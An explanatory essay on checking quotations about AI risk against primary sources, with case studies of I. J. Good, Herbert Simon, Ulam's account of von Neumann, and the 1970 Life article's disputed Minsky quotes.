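# How quotations about AI risk change, and how to check them against primary sources

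## What makes a quotation accurate

Public debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), from accidents and misuse to a loss of human control over advanced systems, relies heavily on short quotations. Writers cite the mathematician Alan Turing, the statistician I. J. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern neural networks. Many of the quotations circulate with missing words, the wrong source or no source. Checking a quotation means comparing it with a primary source, the earliest record of the words made by the speaker or at the event, such as a paper, script, recording or original interview. The comparison is of little use until the checker has decided what counts as a match.

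### Four claims in one pair of quotation marks

Anyone who prints a quotation makes four claims: that these were the words, that this person said or wrote them, that they did so on this occasion, and that the words meant in their original context what they seem to mean where they are quoted. Any one of these claims can be false even if the others are true. In an invented example, an engineer named Ilona Varga tells a parliamentary committee in March 2016, "If nobody fits an override, these systems will probably shut down the grid."

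A newspaper prints "Unless someone installs an override, these systems will probably take down the grid." The speaker, hearing and meaning are right, but the wording isn't Varga's. A blogger copies her sentence exactly and gives the right hearing and date, but attributes it to the witness who sat next to her. A conference speaker puts her name and exact sentence on a slide, but says it comes from a 2019 lecture. A headline writer prints "these systems will probably shut down the grid" with the correct name, committee and date. Varga did say those words in that order, but the headline leaves out her condition and so turns a conditional forecast into an unconditional one.

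The headline writer got the meaning wrong, but leaving out five words did not make the wording wrong. Every quotation leaves out something the speaker said before or after it, and if omission alone counted as wrong wording, no quotation shorter than the complete speech would be accurate.

A quotation can misrepresent what a speaker meant even when every sentence is complete. In 2007 the American network ABC broadcast a clip of the television preacher Frederick Price listing a mansion, a yacht, a private jet and seven luxury cars, and introduced it as a boast. In the full sermon Price was speaking as an imaginary rich man with an empty spiritual life. ABC issued a retraction, and Price sued for defamation. The trial court dismissed his claim, reasoning that the clip was "substantially true" because he really was very rich. Judge Mary Schroeder (2010), writing for a federal appeals court in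 *Price v. Stossel*, reversed that part of the decision. She held that the trial judge should have compared the meaning of the words as broadcast with their meaning in the sermon, not with Price's possessions. The ruling concerned only falsity at an early stage of the case, and the court took no view on damages or intent.

A quotation about AI risk can reproduce a researcher's words exactly and still be inaccurate. A researcher may set out an argument for catastrophe in order to reject it, and a writer can then quote the passage as the researcher's own belief. The quotation is still inaccurate if the forecast came true or the researcher has said similar things elsewhere, because a quotation is a claim about one specific statement.

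### Terms and status labels

In a direct quotation, the writer puts words in quotation marks to present them as exactly what the speaker said or wrote. Reported speech is another person's summary of what a speaker said, not necessarily in the same words ("Varga warned that the grid might fail"). A misquotation changes the wording of the primary source. A misattribution credits the words to the wrong person, work, event or date. The blogger and the conference speaker above both made this kind of error. A spliced quotation joins separate passages so that they read as one statement.

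A citation chain is a series of texts in which each author takes the quotation from the previous text instead of the primary source. A quote site is a website that lists quotations by speaker or subject, often without citing a source. The earliest known appearance of a line is the oldest dated text found so far that contains it, though the line may be older.

The status of a quotation is the verdict of a check.

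| Status | Test | Varga's line |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | A primary source contains the words, and the speaker, occasion and meaning all match | The whole sentence, credited to her at the 2016 hearing |
| Altered | A primary source exists, but the quoted words differ from it, or a cut or a new setting changes their meaning | The headline without the "if" clause |
| Misattributed | A primary source shows a different speaker, work, event or date | The slide that places the sentence in 2019 |
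| Disputed | A contemporary source prints the line, but the speaker denies it or someone gives stated reasons for doubt | A reporter printed it that week, Varga denies it, and no recording survives |
| Unsourced | No search has located a primary source, which does not prove the line false | Quote sites carry it with no date or place |

A quotation with both the wrong words and the wrong speaker gets two labels. "Altered" is a broader term than "misquotation" because it includes the headline, in which every printed word is authentic.

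### What each kind of record can prove

An author's own text ranks highest as a source for a written statement, because there is no more original source to check it against. A checker still has to make sure that a later edition has not changed the wording of the first.

The best record of speech is a complete recording, which preserves the words, voice and tone. The Associated Press' *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) says that a smile or a gesture is sometimes as important as the quotation, and only film records those. An excerpt is much weaker evidence. The clip of Price, for example, recorded the words accurately but was thoroughly misleading about their meaning.

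A script comes next. It is good evidence of what the speaker or a scriptwriter wrote, but speakers depart from their scripts, so it cannot show on its own that the audience heard the line. A transcript is a secondhand record of the event, because someone else listened, chose the punctuation and perhaps tidied the sentences. A careful transcript can still correct a script on what the audience heard.

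An interviewer's report ranks below these, for reasons illustrated by the U.S. Supreme Court case *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). The case arose from Janet Malcolm's profile of the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson, published in *The New Yorker* in 1983. Malcolm had more than 40 hours of taped interviews, but Masson challenged six passages that did not match the tapes. She replied that she had taken notes of some unrecorded conversations, typed them up and thrown away the handwritten originals. Masson denied that she had taken any notes. The justices declined to weigh the typed notes because, at that stage, they had to assume that Masson was telling the truth wherever the tapes did not contradict him. They left it to a jury to decide whether Malcolm had invented anything. Without the tapes, there would have been only her word against his, which is the usual situation with an old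 printed interview.

Later memory ranks last, because a memoir or an anecdote is evidence of what somebody believed years afterwards, even when that person was the speaker. Some newsroom guidance rules out quoting from memory. *Using Sources in Journalism*, a St. Thomas University Writing Centre handout adapted from the Canadian Press stylebook, tells students to paraphrase any remark they did not record.

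A translation is a step less reliable than the record it was made from. Reuters' *Standards & Values* warns in particular against translating a quotation back into the speaker's own language. If a French politician talks to an American newspaper, translating the published English quotation back into French will almost certainly give the wrong words.

### How much a writer may change

The dispute over Malcolm's article also produced a test for altered quotations. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a deliberate alteration counts as knowing falsehood only if it "results in a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". The underlying question is whether the printed version would affect the reader's mind differently from the true one. The Court rejected Masson's argument that any knowing change beyond grammar and syntax made a quotation false, because journalists usually edit speech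 at least slightly before printing it. It also rejected the lower appeals court's rule, which protected an altered quotation if it was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. Readers take quotation marks to mean that they are getting the speaker's words and not an author's interpretation, so that rule would let journalists attribute statements to people who never made them.

Malcolm had Masson say that he took a new middle name because "it sounded better", while on tape he said he "just liked it". The Court found no material difference. She also had him say that two senior colleagues saw him as an "intellectual gigolo". On tape he said that he was much too junior for them to be seen with him, and the Court thought that a jury could find those meanings materially different. Another passage left out part of Masson's account of how his superior dismissed him and urged him to keep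 silent about it. In the article, the only reason given for silence is that it was "the honorable thing", and Masson replies that his superior "had the wrong man". On tape, Masson said his superior had also suggested that he would save face and might one day get his job back. Without those inducements, Masson appears to be refusing to act honourably rather than refusing a bargain. The Court held that five of the six passages could go to a jury.

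The test only determines what a public figure must prove in a libel suit. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury in a second trial found some of the statements false and one of them defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that libel requires. A writer can therefore publish a false quotation without being liable for libel.

Justice Byron White, in a partial dissent that Justice Antonin Scalia joined, thought the test too lenient even for libel. He argued that putting words in quotation marks asserts that the person spoke them, so an author who knows the person did not is knowingly stating a falsehood. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, the reporter "may lie a little, but not too much". His view is debatable as libel law, because the majority had to protect a free press from ruinous suits, but it is hard to dispute as a standard of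 accuracy, because an author who is unsure of the wording can always paraphrase with little effort.

The Associated Press has a rule close to White's. Its journalists may not alter a quotation, even to correct grammar. They paraphrase a flawed one, use ellipses rarely, and never let an ellipsis change the speaker's meaning. Other agencies are less strict about small corrections. Reuters says that correcting a grammatical error "may be valid", but it forbids rewording a phrase and allows deleting redundant words only if the meaning stays the same. Michelle MacAfee, a former Canadian Press reporter, says the agency corrects obvious and embarrassing slips and removes "ahs". A corrected verb in an old newspaper quotation is therefore weak evidence that the reporter was careless.

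The rules give different results for Varga's sentence. If she says "these system" on the recording and a reporter prints "these systems", the correction easily passes the test in *Masson* but breaks the Associated Press rule. The Canadian Press would probably have made the same correction.

Now suppose the reporter drops "probably". The Associated Press rule forbids this too, even with an ellipsis, because the cut changes the sense. The answer under *Masson* is less certain, but the better answer is that the change is material. In a forecast, the degree of confidence is a large part of what the expert is asserting, and a reader who sees "will" instead of "will probably" learns something false about her view. A jury might still think the loss trivial, because people often say "probably" in ordinary talk.

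A ban on altering words does not catch the dropped condition, because the headline writer altered none and only started the quotation late. Readers would see no sign of the cut, since Associated Press style puts no ellipsis at the beginning or end of a quotation, as PR Daily's *How to use the ellipsis in AP style* explains. The headline does break a separate Associated Press rule against taking quotations out of context. It also fails under *Masson*, where the justices observed that an exact quotation can distort meaning. The Online News Association's *Quotations* gives an even shorter example, in which a president says "I will go to war … but only if necessary" and a reporter ends the quotation at "war".

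A checker can use the strict newsroom rule to decide whether a quotation is "altered", and *Masson* to decide how much the alteration matters. Under the newsroom rule, a quotation is altered if the words inside the quotation marks have any unmarked change, even one that corrects a plural, or if a cut or change of context distorts the meaning. The checker should also record whether the alteration was material under *Masson*. A writer can make a marked cut if the hedges, conditions and negations remain, but a quotation that needs more changes belongs in reported speech.

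### Testimony and priority

Quotations do two jobs in the debate about AI risk, and an error that ruins one may leave the other almost untouched.

Quotations about AI risk most often serve as expert testimony. The writer wants the reader to take a danger more or less seriously because a qualified person does. Some of the force comes from who is speaking. In *Masson* the U.S. Supreme Court noted that people readily believe statements that damage the person making them, and a warning from someone who helped build the technology gains credibility in much the same way. Above all, a quotation used as testimony must preserve the speaker's meaning, including how confident they were, what conditions they attached, what kind of system they were discussing, and whether they were giving a personal view at all. Without "probably" and the "if" clause, Varga's quotation expresses a position she never took.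 If the reporter had instead written "take down" for "shut down", her testimony would still have been accurate in meaning. A small error in the date would also usually do little harm, unless she had changed her mind between the two dates.

A quotation can also be used to show who said something first. For that purpose, the date and the record matter most. If a second engineer gave the same warning in 2018, the slide that quotes Varga's sentence exactly but moves it to 2019 wrongly places her second. The missing "probably" hardly affects her claim to have raised the danger. Exact wording becomes decisive when the claim is that she coined a phrase, because a paraphrase or a reporter's summary cannot show that she used it.

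The question of who said a line first also changes which records are most useful. A filmed interview from 2021 in which Varga recalls her warning is excellent evidence of what she said in 2021 but poor evidence of what she said in 2016, so a newspaper report from the week of the hearing is more useful. Even that report shows only that the line originated no later than the report's date. An older document may still turn up, so it is more careful to write "earliest known" than "first" until the search has covered every place where one could be.

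## Dropped, joined and substituted words

Writers who change a quotation usually shorten it. The best evidence comes from online quotations that Jure Leskovec, Lars Backstrom and Jon Kleinberg collected for *Meme-tracking and the Dynamics of the News Cycle* (2009). Other researchers later searched the collection for changes. The quotations date from the months around the 2008 American presidential election, so they reflect the habits of people writing about news and politics, not AI in particular.

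### How quotations change in copying

Leskovec's project, MemeTracker, collected about 900,000 news stories and blog posts a day from a million online sources. Its software extracted the text between quotation marks and linked two phrases if they differed by at most one word or shared ten words in a row. It then divided the resulting network into clusters, each meant to hold every version of one remark. One cluster in MemeTracker's *Visualizations and plots* has 61 versions of "lipstick on a pig", a phrase from the campaign.

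Some versions in a cluster come from separate remarks, not copying errors. *Memes Online* (Simmons, Adamic and Adar, 2011) found a cluster that mixed Barack Obama's lipstick remark of September 2008 with a similar one that his opponent, John McCain, had made in February 2007. To be more confident that one writer had copied another, the researchers studied posts that linked to an earlier post in the same cluster. This left 61,511 links among 9,208 websites, but only 3% of all the mentions in the data. They distinguished trimming or extending a quotation at its ends from altering the words inside it. Blogs copied exactly more often than mainstream news sites, where journalists typically made changes by cutting or extending. When bloggers changed a quotation, they were about 5% more likely than journalists to alter its words.

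Omodei, Poibeau and Cointet (2012), in *Multi-Level Modeling of Quotation Families Morphogenesis*, estimated how often each kind of change happens by regrouping the quotations with their own method and counting how often a copy produced a version that had not appeared before. The curves they fitted imply that about 2% of copies of a 20-word quotation produced a new trimmed version, while about 0.4% produced a new version with one word added, removed or replaced. For eight-word quotations the rates were closer, at about 1.5% and 0.9%. Omodei and colleagues suggest that people often retype short quotations from memory but paste long ones, and that a quotation of more than 20 words usually contains a part that makes sense alone.

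Their rate for trimming is probably too high. Two judges checked a sample of the groups and accepted only 58% of the quotations as belonging in them, and the method would usually count a phrase that didn't belong as a trimmed version.

Swapping one word for another is rarer still. Lerique and Roth (2016) studied 2.6 million occurrences of 141,324 quotations in *The semantic drift of quotations in blogspace*, a preprint of their 2018 article in *Cognitive Science*. They had first excluded quotations of fewer than five words and those that circulated for more than 80 days. They found 40,868 cases in which a quotation differed by one word from the previous day's most common version. After they discarded spelling variants, abbreviations, changes to very common words and some other false matches, 6,177 substitutions remained, or about one for every 420 occurrences.

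The new word was often close in meaning to the old one. "Scared" became "afraid", "crisis" became "problem", and McCain's "I admire Senator Obama" became "I respect Senator Obama". Lerique and Roth found that writers tended to replace words that are hard to recall with easier ones. They assume most changes were involuntary, since any reader could catch a deliberate one by checking the original. That is plausible for "scared" and "afraid", but less so for the change from "socialism for the rich" to "welfare for the rich", which a blogger could have made for political reasons.

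The filter probably removed some of the substitutions that matter most in a forecast. Lists of very common words usually include "not", "if" and "will", so the total of 6,177 is a poor measure of how often writers reverse a claim or make it more certain. Someone also probably swapped two digits when copying the size of the original collection. Lerique and Roth, like Omodei and colleagues, give it as 310,457 distinct quotations, but Simmons and colleagues give 310,547.

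Even if new errors are rare, most readers can see the wrong words, because later writers copy the error. In his August 2008 convention speech, Obama said of Osama bin Laden that McCain would not even "follow him to the cave where he lives". Simmons and colleagues found that 84% of mentions had the wrong wording, such as "go to the cave". They think people blogging during the speech introduced the error and others copied it. But they note elsewhere in the paper that bloggers may have had parts of Obama's prepared text in advance. If he departed from it on stage, many writers could have printed the scripted words without copying one another.

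Repeated copying also seems to make quotations shorter. Simmons and colleagues found that the typical quotation lengthened as attention to it rose and shortened after attention peaked, and that shorter versions tended to be more popular. In a comparison set of 8,091 blog posts that cited *New York Times* articles directly, quotations also became shorter over time, but less sharply and without the early growth. This suggests that chains of copying account for much of the shortening. The comparison is loose, however, because each *New York Times* group contained all the quotations from posts about one article, not versions of a single remark.

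### The restoration test

A checker can judge whether a cut or substitution matters by comparing what a reader would conclude with and without it. The checker first writes one sentence stating what a reader would conclude from the printed quotation about the point it is used to support. The checker then restores the original words from the primary source, reads the surrounding passage and writes the conclusion again. The change is material if the two conclusions differ in how certain the speaker was, what conditions applied, what the claim covered or whether the speaker welcomed the outcome.

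It helps to write the first conclusion before looking at the source, because checkers who already know about a missing condition can easily persuade themselves that every reader would have assumed it.

The test is close to the one in *Masson*, but it needs a limit because almost anything in a long paper could affect how someone reads one sentence. A reasonable limit is to restore whatever the speaker attached to the claim, including the rest of the sentence, a neighbouring sentence that qualifies it, and any earlier argument the speaker refers back to. Remarks elsewhere in the work are separate evidence about the speaker's views, so leaving them out does not alter the quotation, although it may still misrepresent the speaker.

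### Good's "last invention"

*Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (Good, 1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He continued, "Thus the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

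Most quotations stop after the first 14 of the 30 words in Good's sentence. They omit the condition after the comma, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Without the condition, a reader concludes that people will have nothing left to invent once the machine exists. In Good's full sentence, they still need a way to control it. A method of control is itself an invention, so if the machine does not provide one, people will have to devise it themselves, and the machine will not be the last invention they need.

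In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat quotes the full sentence and objects to the usual cut. He takes Good to mean that people will not know how to control the machine and will depend on it to tell them. That reading goes slightly further than the text, because Good does not rule out that people could work out a method of control themselves. In that case, the machine would still not be the last invention they needed.

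The headline on Barrat's excerpt also drops the word "need". Good meant that people would no longer have to invent anything, whereas "the last thing we ever invent" could just as well describe human extinction. The headline is not a misquotation, because it does not claim to give Good's words.

Barrat says that writers "almost always" leave out the condition. He gives no count, but examples are easy to find. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, puts a full stop after "make", with no ellipsis, so the sentence looks complete. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* ends the quotation the same way. Barrat also stops at "make" when he first quotes the sentence, but he marks the cut with an ellipsis and prints the whole sentence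 a few paragraphs later.

Associated Press style allows writers to cut a quotation off mid-sentence without an ellipsis, but readers who see a full stop there have no reason to look for the rest of the sentence.

Cutting the condition matters when the sentence is quoted as evidence of what Good expected, because it changes what a reader believes about his views. It doesn't affect MIRI's explanation of what an intelligence explosion is, or History of Information's claim about who originated the concept of the technological singularity. MIRI had no obvious motive for hiding the danger, since the same FAQ explains how a superintelligent machine could harm people and argues that constraints built into it would probably fail. The full sentence would have given MIRI early support for its own argument.

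### Good's opening sentence and the date of his paper

Barrat says that writers also tend to leave out the opening sentence of Good's paper: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He connects it with Good's wartime work on code-breaking machines at Bletchley Park, and suggests Good thought that humans could not think well enough on their own to solve problems such as the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. That is Barrat's interpretation, but the sentence makes clear that Good wanted the machine built soon when he wrote it. His former assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind.

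The opening sentence is separate from the one about the last invention, so a writer can quote the second without the first. The omission becomes serious when the quotation supports a claim about whether Good wanted people to build the machine. He thought that people needed it and would also need a way to control it. A writer who restores the condition about control but leaves out the opening sentence could present him as an opponent of the whole project, and one who quotes only the opening sentence could present him as an enthusiast who saw no problem.

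A reader who checks only the paper's abstract will find neither statement. The abstract gives the definition and the argument about machine design, then turns to Good's theory of how the brain stores memory and meaning.

It would also be wrong to put both sentences inside one pair of quotation marks. "Thus" in the "last invention" sentence refers to the argument that machines could design better machines. If a writer placed that sentence directly after the line about survival, the quotation would use only Good's words but make him seem to infer the last invention from humanity's need for rescue, which he did not do. Simmons and colleagues mention a more famous splice, "Elementary, my dear Watson". Sherlock Holmes often says "elementary" and "my dear Watson", but never together in that form. None of the three studies of the MemeTracker data counts joins separately, so they cannot show how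 common splicing is.

Good's paper is also cited with two dates. MIRI and History of Information give 1965, and other bibliographies give 1966. Both dates refer to the same paper, which starts on page 31 of volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*. Citing the volume and page lets a reader find it under either year, and a checker who needs the exact date should look at the printed volume. The difference doesn't change what Good meant, and it has little effect on his claim to priority, since he had described the idea in print several years earlier.

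### Simon's twenty-year forecast

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Critics of AI forecasting often quote this as an example of early hype. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation, checked the original passage and concluded that the usual reading exaggerates it.

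Simon was discussing which jobs people would still do in twenty years. His sentence about machines begins with "Technologically". In the next, which begins with "Economically", he says people will keep their greatest comparative advantage in some manual work, the control of some machinery, some kinds of problem-solving and some face-to-face services. He expected people to spend less time on an organisation's daily work and more on maintaining the system that did it.

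Comparative advantage depends on what each worker gives up by doing one task instead of another. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or dig two trenches, while a man can process ten invoices or dig one trench. The machine is faster at both. But it gives up 50 invoices for each trench it digs, while the man gives up only ten. As long as machine time is limited, the firm gains by giving the trenches to the man.

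The cut is material because it removes Simon's description of the work he thought people would still do. If a writer uses the short quotation to show that Simon expected human work to disappear by 1980, the full passage contradicts that claim.

On the evidence, the quotation is still a fair example of technical overconfidence if the writer's point is that Simon expected too much of the technology. Muehlhauser thinks it unclear that Simon meant anything like human-level machine intelligence, because Simon left people an advantage in many areas. But comparative advantage does not require people to be better than machines at anything. In the example above, the man still digs the trenches even though the machine digs twice as fast. Simon can therefore have meant "any work" literally and still have expected people to have jobs. In a 1957 talk he had also predicted that, "in a visible future",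 machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

Muehlhauser's reading can't be dismissed, because Simon lists some kinds of problem-solving among human strengths and may have thought machines would do such work badly or at great expense. Simon also refers to an earlier argument for the technical claim, so a full check would have to include it. A careful writer should at least keep "technologically", so that readers know the forecast is about what machines could do, not about who would have jobs.

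### One small word in Minsky's forecast

Changing one word can alter a quotation's meaning as much as dropping a clause. In 1961 Marvin Minsky said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." If a writer changed "may" to "will", the sentence would look like a failed prediction, because Minsky died in 2016, before any machine had surpassed people in general intelligence. Minsky said only that this was possible, so the outcome does not refute him.

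The change would also hide how Minsky's confidence grew. Six years later, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky predicted that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines. He had earlier written "may", but this time he added "I am convinced". That difference matters to anyone tracing the rise of optimism in early AI research.

Restoring context can also make a speaker sound more confident. Just before the 1961 sentence, Minsky said he was "very optimistic about the eventual outcome" of work on machine problem-solving. Quoting only the sentence with "may" would preserve his exact words but could make him sound more doubtful than he was. If the subject is how hopeful Minsky felt, the earlier sentence belongs in the quotation, or at least in a paraphrase beside it.

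### When a cut does no harm

Many cuts pass the test easily. For example, Carly Fiorina, the former head of Hewlett-Packard, said in September 2008 that the Republican Party would not stand by while its vice-presidential candidate, Sarah Palin, faced sexist attacks. The version that Omodei and colleagues treat as the original continues with a remark about how women react to sexist treatment, and appears 16 times in the data. The most common version, which appears 56 times, keeps only the first part. A reader who wants to know whether the party would defend Palin reaches the same conclusion from either. The longer version contains an ellipsis, so it may also be incomplete.

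A short quotation can also be safer than a long one. Simmons and colleagues point out that a short phrase is easier to copy exactly and offers fewer places for a later writer to cut. Omodei and colleagues found that quotations of around eight words changed the most and shorter ones were more stable. Readers may also skip a long quotation and miss a condition that the writer took care to include.

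To explain an intelligence explosion, MIRI needed to quote only Good's definition and his argument that machines could design better machines. It could have ended the quotation where Good says that human intelligence "would be left far behind". Instead, it included half of the next sentence, leaving out the condition Good attached to his promise.

A writer who wants the "last invention" line can quote Good's condition and paraphrase the rest. For example, Good thought people would never need to invent anything else, but only if the machine were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This quotes 11 of Good's words instead of the usual 14, and if the next writer copies only the quotation, they will still include the condition.

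## Reported speech that becomes a direct quotation

Some well-known quotations come from another person's account of what the speaker said, unlike the shortened quotations from Good and Simon, which came from their own writing.

Suppose a reporter at Varga's hearing writes, fairly, that she warned the grid might fail. A columnist reads the report, adds quotation marks, and writes, "The grid might fail," Varga warned. A conference speaker then copies the columnist's version onto a slide with Varga's name and the year, but mentions neither journalist. Varga never spoke that sentence, though nobody in the chain changed much.

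Grammar sometimes makes it harder to turn reported speech into a direct quotation. "She feared that her own design was unsafe" needs new pronouns and a new tense before it can pass as Varga's speech, while "The grid might fail" can be put in quotation marks unchanged.

This error is hard to catch with a search. When a writer has changed a speaker's words, the checker finds different wording in the source. Here the quoted words match the reporter's exactly, and most search engines ignore quotation marks, so the quotation looks accurate. The checker has to read the source sentence to see whose words they are. If the reporter's name is also lost, readers can't judge how reliable the reporter was.

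### Ulam's account of a conversation with von Neumann

Writers often credit the mathematician John von Neumann with the first use of "singularity" for a break in history caused by technology. The source is a memorial article that his friend Stanislaw Ulam published in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in 1958, the year after von Neumann died. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

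Ulam put no quotation marks around any of this. He probably left them out deliberately, since he had just used them for von Neumann's remark about how humanity might lose its present interest in science. He also didn't say who held the view, only that the conversation "centered on" the subject. The phrase could be von Neumann's, Ulam's, or a summary of what both men said.

The exact words are therefore Ulam's. A writer who puts them in quotation marks and credits them to von Neumann has misattributed them, even though von Neumann may well have said something close.

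Ulam's account is still good evidence that he and von Neumann discussed runaway technological change, because Ulam took part in the conversation and knew von Neumann well. It is much weaker evidence that von Neumann coined the term, since Ulam's article shows only that Ulam had it in print by 1958. The sentence also doesn't mention intelligent machines, so anyone who presents it as an early warning about AI has added that subject.

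### What *Life* printed in November 1970

Ulam's readers could see that he was summarising. Marvin Minsky's best-known quotations about the dangers of AI are a harder problem, because the reporter added the quotation marks himself.

On 20 November 1970 the American magazine *Life* published Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Darrach had also talked to Minsky, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and attributed to him four remarks that people still repeat.

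The most famous example is Minsky's supposed forecast that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then start educating itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

Later in the article Minsky warns that if computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive at the computers' "sufferance". He adds, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." He says of the Pentagon officials who paid for most AI research, "I have warned them again and again", and complains that they don't seem to understand the danger. Finally, Darrach asks whether evolution in circuits has replaced evolution in living tissue. Minsky answers "And why not?" and calls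 the human brain "just a computer that happens to be made out of meat".

Most readers never see the passage just before the "pets" line. In it, Darrach reports that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert believed people would have to solve the problem of control before they put computers in charge of anything essential to society's survival. Darrach then imagines, in his own voice, a computer that runs the economy or the nuclear defences and ranks its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. In the warning that follows, Minsky describes what could happen if people handed over control too early, but does not predict that they would.

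Darrach moves between quotation and summary without much warning. When he asks what guarantee people have that machines will act in their interests, he attributes the answer (none, unless we provide it) with "says Minsky" but uses no quotation marks. He then discusses a supercomputer that overrides its own ethical instructions, without naming a speaker, and ends with his own comment that there "need be no question of computer malice".

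*Life* then printed that comment in quotation marks as a large heading on the same page, which made a reporter's prose look like somebody's direct speech. A reader who skimmed the page would naturally attribute the words to Minsky, whose name appears throughout it. Another heading presented part of Minsky's forecast, that computers "will be playing office politics", as an unqualified statement with no speaker or date. The "pets" sentence also became a heading, without the two sentences that come before it.

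### The case against Darrach

Muehlhauser collected the evidence against the article and quotes two historians of AI. Pamela McCorduck reported that AI researchers felt they had been the victims of "outright lies", and that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations attributed to him. Daniel Crevier wrote that Minsky "vehemently denied" the three-to-eight-year forecast when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up".

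The most damaging testimony comes from Bertram Raphael, a leader of the Shakey project who spent a lot of time with Darrach. He told McCorduck that Darrach had completely taken the team in by seeming sincere, and that many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context".

Raphael also disputed the article's opening scene. Darrach describes a scientist typing an order to push a block off a platform. The robot sets off down a corridor at about four miles an hour and looks in at each open door until it finds the platform in the fourth room. It can't climb up, so it pushes a ramp into place, drives up and nudges the block off. Darrach says he got gooseflesh watching it think. According to Raphael, the team was switching computer systems the whole time Darrach was there and never demonstrated anything for him.

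The dates fit Raphael's story. Cyberneticzoo's *1967 – "Shakey"*, a history of the robot, quotes his 1976 book *The Thinking Computer*, which says the team finished one version of the system in late 1969 and another by the end of 1971, after replacing practically everything except the vehicle. Darrach's article appeared about halfway between the two. This support is limited because Raphael is the source of both the dates and the accusation, although in the book he was recounting the machine's history, not answering Darrach.

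The same history dates a real test that closely resembles Darrach's scene to 7 October 1969. SRI's researchers told Shakey to push a box off a platform, and it found a ramp, moved it into position, rolled up it and pushed the box off. Darrach therefore did not invent the feat, but if Raphael is right, he falsely claimed to have seen it, perhaps working from the laboratory's own descriptions. That matters for the quotations, because a reporter willing to do that might also claim to have had conversations that he did not have.

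Other mistakes in the article matter less. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing" and spelled the robot's name "Shaky" throughout. These errors are careless, but someone can get names wrong and still take good notes, and most people would spell the word "Shaky" after hearing it. His claim that a suitably equipped Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth is more worrying, because Crevier says the real robot could barely manage a straight corridor. Someone who exaggerated the robot's abilities that much could also have shortened a timetable.

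The timetable is also the part of the forecast that fits worst with Minsky's other statements. His 1967 forecast had allowed a generation, which means 1987 even if a generation is only 20 years. The forecast in *Life* means 1973 to 1978. Darrach's own article makes 1973 look like an oddly early date for a machine to be reading Shakespeare. He reports that Minsky and Papert had begun a two-year crash effort that autumn to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert said it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that Mary, who had a little lamb, didn't have it for lunch.

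Darrach says he checked the forecast with other AI researchers. He reports that many thought it a little wishful and that "give us 15 years" was a common reply, but that all agreed such a machine would come. Respondents to a 1972 survey, which Muehlhauser also cites, were more cautious. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Darrach may have happened to meet the optimists. The field did have some, including I. J. Good, who in 1970 predicted an ultraintelligent machine for about 1994, give or take ten years. So the 15-year reply is believable, but given the survey, it is doubtful that the reply represented the field.

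### The case for him

A denial also comes from someone with an interest in the matter. Minsky had reasons to disown the article even if every word was accurate. The article made him look reckless to his colleagues and showed him complaining in a popular magazine about the officials who funded research like his.

Crevier places Minsky's denial at the time of publication, when even the earliest date in the forecast was more than two years away, so Minsky wasn't trying to escape a prediction that had already failed. By 1997 it had failed badly, so "made up" deserves less weight.

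Another weakness of the 1997 interview is that Minsky may have misremembered his earlier views. He said there that in 1970 he had believed in "realism", and illustrated it with a quip by the AI pioneer John McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years. The earliest use of the quip by Minsky that Muehlhauser could find is from 1981, and the earliest similar remark he found from McCarthy is from 1977. Muehlhauser leaves open whether both men already thought this way in 1970. But Minsky's "I am convinced" of 1967 is hard to reconcile with an estimate of up to four hundred years. If he misremembered how confident he had been, he could also have misremembered what he told a reporter.

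Raphael's accusation has limits too. He said the quotations were imaginary *or* out of context, and a quotation out of context can still contain the speaker's real words. He could speak with authority about what happened at SRI in California, but he was probably repeating what he had heard about Darrach's conversations with Minsky, who was based on the other side of the country.

Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints part of an article that Minsky himself published in the magazine four years before Darrach's. He argued that nothing in principle prevents a program from improving itself, and that once people had devised programs that really could improve themselves, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". He left open whether people could "retain some sort of control of the machines, assuming that we would want to". An overlapping passage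 in the IEEE Computer Society's *Marvin Lee Minsky* adds that it is unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop".

Most of the substance of the *Life* quotations is already there, including machines that improve themselves quickly, overtake people and may escape human control. The three-to-eight-year timetable is missing, and so is anything as vivid as the remark about pets. The tone is also cooler, and the phrase "assuming that we would want to" does not read as a warning.

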